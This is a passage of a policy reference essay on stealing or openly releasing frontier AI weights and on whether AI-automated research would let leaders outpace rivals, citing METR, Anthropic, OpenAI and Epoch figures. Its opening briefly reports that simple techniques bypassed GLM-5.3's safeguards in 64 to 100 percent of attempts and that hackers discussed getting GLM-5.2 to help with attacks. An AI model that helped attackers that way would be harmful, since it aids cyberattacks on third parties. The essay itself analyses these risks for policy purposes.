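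Once an open model catches up, nobody can take it back. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor people who run downloaded weights, ban them or restore safeguards they removed. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with, and Fasano and colleagues got around them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Attackers were already interested in such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could make GLM-5.2 help them.

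An open release therefore ends the defenders' advantage at that level of capability against all attackers at once. Systems that their owners secured in the earlier months are still harder to attack after the release, while organisations that did nothing in that time only had the threat postponed. Defenders can also download the open model, and those with access to newer closed models may still be ahead.

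A secret theft would give the model to only one state, but that state's targets would still believe they had time to prepare.

### Why the cyber record can't settle premise 4

A short lead is unusually useful to defenders in software, because the model that finds a flaw can often help fix it, and a company can send the fix to millions of computers within days. Toner's other examples of preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment, take longer. Five months might be enough to repair a browser but too short to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

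For other uses of a stolen model, there may be nothing to patch. If a state used it to plan military operations or a company used it to build a better product, the leader's benefit from extra months would depend on what the leader did with its own model in that time. The lag also varies between fields. AISI says its cyber tests can't be used to infer the gap in other capabilities, and K3's results show how far a model's general score and its cyber skills can diverge.

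## Whether AI-automated research would end catch-up and make delay valuable again

A leader can use extra months to build its next model. If its current model does much of that work, the leader makes more progress each month than it used to, so a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. AI-automated research could therefore make even a short delay to theft valuable, although rivals still match each model within months.

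### How a fixed lead comes to cover more ground

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be responsible for today's biggest advances in AI. He says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that a company whose model could do their work might run thousands or even millions of copies of it. More chips would mean more copies, and each generation of models could help design a better one. People call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), though they disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the name applies.

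Suppose a leader finishes a model that triples its pace of progress, and a rival finishes an equal model seven months later. The lag is still seven months, but in that time the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at its earlier pace. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap between them grows from 8 points to almost 25, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. (This example and the other calculations in this section are this reference's own, unless a source is named.)

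Once the rival has an equal model, it can triple its own pace if it has enough chips to run copies of the model and their experiments. With fewer chips, it might speed up by only 50%. The table compares these cases a year after the leader finished its model, when the leader has made as much progress as would ordinarily take 36 months.

| How the rival gets the model | Rival's pace from then on | Distance behind, in months of ordinary progress | Backward-looking gap, in months | Forward-looking gap, in months |
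|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds an equal one by month 7 | 3 times normal | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Builds an equal one by month 7 | 1.5 times normal | 28.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Steals it in month 1 | 3 times normal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Steals it in month 1 | 1.5 times normal | 19.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

Theft gives the rival the research-accelerating model six months early. Those six months are worth 18 months of ordinary progress to the rival with plenty of chips and nine months to the one without. Under the timing formula, security that holds for a year still denies the rival only six months of access to the model, but each of those months is now worth much more. Premise 1, that rivals match a new model within months, can therefore stay true while premise 4, that those months are worth little, becomes false.

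The backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, also becomes a worse guide to how long the rival will take to catch up. A rival that builds its own model but has few chips is 9.5 months behind by this measure, but at its own pace it needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

### What a stolen model would add to a rival's research

How much a better model speeds up research is uncertain. As a rough estimate, a developer using today's best model might get twice as much research done as one using a model seven months older, with the same staff and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that each additional point on Epoch's index has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. Seven months of ordinary progress is about 8 points, and eight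 successive 9 percent gains roughly double productivity.

The other figure comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff had reported half that gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures rely on employees' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

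A rival doesn't have to use its own models for research, though. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, says that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their AI research as well as distilling them. A company that can get a Claude account through a reseller already has some of the benefit of stealing the model.

A rival can't buy access to a model that nobody sells. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came from a series of internal models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. None had been released when METR published its report on November 5. The July model could therefore have been stolen at any time in the previous three months or more, while no customer could use it.

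Stolen weights might not be enough to reproduce the whole speed-up. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that showing exactly what drives the acceleration could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, some of the speed-up comes from knowing how to use the models, and a thief would have to steal that knowledge separately or work it out. That knowledge could also help a rival that has only its own models.

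### Forecasts of the gap

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research, China steals both American methods and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028. The forecasters attribute this lag to compute. They assume that China puts 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. That gap is much smaller than the one between the two countries' total compute.

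This forecast doesn't show that theft would achieve little. The lag of three to six months already includes the help China gets from stolen models, so we can't infer from it how long the lag would be without them. A few months would also matter far more in this scenario than they do now. The forecasters consider near-superintelligent systems that make the research workforce a thousand times larger, with each worker as productive as the best human researcher. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the workers must still share the same chips for experiments. At that pace, the leader would make more than six years of ordinary progress in three months.

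The same calculation gives a rough idea of what would happen earlier. If speed rises with the workforce according to a power law, then

1000ᵏ = 25, so k ≈ 0.47

and a tenfold increase in research labour would make progress about 10⁰·⁴⁷ ≈ 2.9 times as fast. A tenfold increase is the first of the three stages in Greenblatt's forecast, and he expects thieves to be able to take such a model easily. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he adds that states will probably understand by then that the model is worth stealing, but may not yet treat AI as a top priority. Most of the protection at this stage might therefore come from the thief's lack of urgency. He expects states to be more aware of the value of theft by the next stage, when AI outperforms the best human experts.

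Anthropic's essay describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the models released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China remains a few months behind. The outcome depends on whether Washington closes the routes by which Chinese companies get American chips and model outputs. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound faster as models do more of the research.

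These scenarios have no probabilities attached, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Its three recommendations cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but not the security of weights. That omission is significant because, with a 24-month lead, a state that stole a model in month 1 would save 23 months, compared with about 5.5 months today.

Epoch AI was more cautious in April 2026, judging that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected this to change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then use the best models more heavily in their own research, so the gap in capability might grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

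### Why followers might still keep up

Followers can automate their research too. The skill they need most for this is programming, where Chinese models come closest to American ones. ChinaTalk notes that Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign against Claude concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. If Chinese models were four points behind at research work rather than eight, the leader's tools would make its researchers about 1.4 times as productive as the rival's, instead of twice as productive.

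AI could also help a follower rebuild methods it hasn't seen. Models have become very good at reproducing published work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But a leader wouldn't publish the code for a method it wants to keep secret, so a follower would have less to work from.

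*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a closer test of that task, called InnovationEval. In it, AI agents try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human researchers' technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved only 15 percent of its improvement, although they had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. These are early results from a single technique, and a real follower could also learn from rumours, the leader's former employees and the leader's released models. Still, there is little evidence so far that AI makes secret methods easy to recover.

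Another possibility is that the leader's acceleration runs out. Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

rate of improvement = Lᵏ × A¹⁻ᵇ

L is the amount of research labour, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given capability. The exponent k sets how much extra labour helps, and b sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research. If AI labour can't grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, the leader slows and followers get closer.

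AI might also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think that limits like this could produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then returns to normal. A leader would reach such a limit first, and a follower that reached it several months later would have caught up. Stolen weights would therefore be worth most during the spurt.

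The supply of chips for experiments is another limit, but it doesn't help the follower in the same way. Experiments already use most of developers' research compute, and automated researchers can propose them much faster than a company can run them. This limit slows the leader, but a rival with fewer chips reaches it sooner. It also restricts what a thief could do with the stolen model, as in the table's example of a thief that speeds up by only half.

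### How much AI is speeding up research now

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leading" on Anthropic's scale means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude did at least large pieces under close direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, but none of the areas Anthropic measured was fully automated.

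The share of work that AI leads isn't the same as the speed of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR reviewed that part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

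METR's own assessment in November found more acceleration. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI. At that pace, a seven-month lead represents as much progress as about 13 months did before.

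The result depends partly on models that the public can't test. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. The finding surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or research may hit a bottleneck.

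The gap between staff who feel 12 times as productive and progress that is 1.9 times as fast shows why bottlenecks matter. If a share p of the research process becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer gains from speeding up one component. With s = 12, a total of 1.9 implies that AI accelerates about half of the process. Even infinitely fast AI would then only raise the total to 2.1. If staff are really three times as productive, AI accelerates about 71 percent of the process and the limit is 3.5. (The comparison is rough, because 1.9 is an average over a year and 12 describes only the newest model.)

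Such limits can change: human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but a company can automate review too. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

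OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT. That is 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, though the two figures cover different periods.

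OpenAI had said in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it now had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of how much staff use agents. In a November update, also called *Research acceleration*, it estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

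| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

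In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. By that estimate, the agents are worth about as much as having 1.4 times the compute (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4). This benefit is substantial but much smaller than the compute advantage American developers already have over Chinese ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts of imminent runaway progress. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, on tests that a program can mark. Real research is messier, and Naam finds that models manage much shorter tasks inside the companies than the chart suggests. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more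 slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

Naam's argument is stronger against full automation than against the more modest claim that AI has doubled the pace of research. A company can speed up its research by giving AI agents thousands of short tasks, even if no agent can work alone for a week. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the large acceleration, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

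Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself without any more people or chips if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. This is because each new point takes about 15 percent more research effort than the last when compute is fixed. They estimate that AI contributes 9 percent, so growth in staff and chips still has to supply the rest. They say that AI's contribution has been increasing and could pass the threshold soon.

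This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace while the company still depended on hiring and new data centres to maintain it. A rival that stole one model and added no other resources therefore couldn't expect its research to keep accelerating. It would get a large one-time increase in productivity, but would still need more chips to build on it.

Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks. METR had unusual access to Anthropic but couldn't publish most of what persuaded it. InnovationEval is independent and gives the least impressive result, but it tests whether agents can invent a method without help, while most of the reported speed-up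 comes from agents assisting people. This evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. It is much weaker evidence that other leading developers have doubled their pace, or that followers can't do the same with similar models.

### What would show that catch-up is ending

If automated research were leaving followers behind, the gap in points would start to grow before the backward-looking lag did. Longer waits for a match would be the clearest confirmation. Among the record-setting American models that Chinese developers had overtaken by September 2026, the longest wait was 9.4 months. If several record-setting models in a row went unmatched for more than a year, it would be hard to argue that rivals still catch up within months.

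Longer waits wouldn't prove that automation was the cause, because the chip rule of November 2026 and the new defences against distillation should have the same effect. Both arrived at about the time Anthropic's research accelerated. Automation would be a better explanation if the gap kept growing while the ratio of compute stayed the same. If American developers with plenty of chips but weaker models also fell further behind the leaders, a shortage of chips couldn't be the reason.

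Followers might instead keep matching each model in six or seven months while the leaders move twice as fast. That would mean the followers were automating their research successfully, but they would also be twice as far behind in capability at any given moment.

Outsiders could miss any of this if companies keep their best models in-house. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the compute used to train their models, their spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run models for research.

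OpenAI has proposed a measure that could be compared between developers, called perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the results OpenAI published for its own models, including an internal model it had not released. Anyone can calculate perplexity for an open-weight model, so researchers could compare Chinese models with unreleased American ones if everyone used the same text and allowed for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

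The comparison would cover only pretraining. OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although they came out almost three years apart and reasoning training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A follower could therefore match the leader's perplexity and still lack the model that was speeding up the leader's research.
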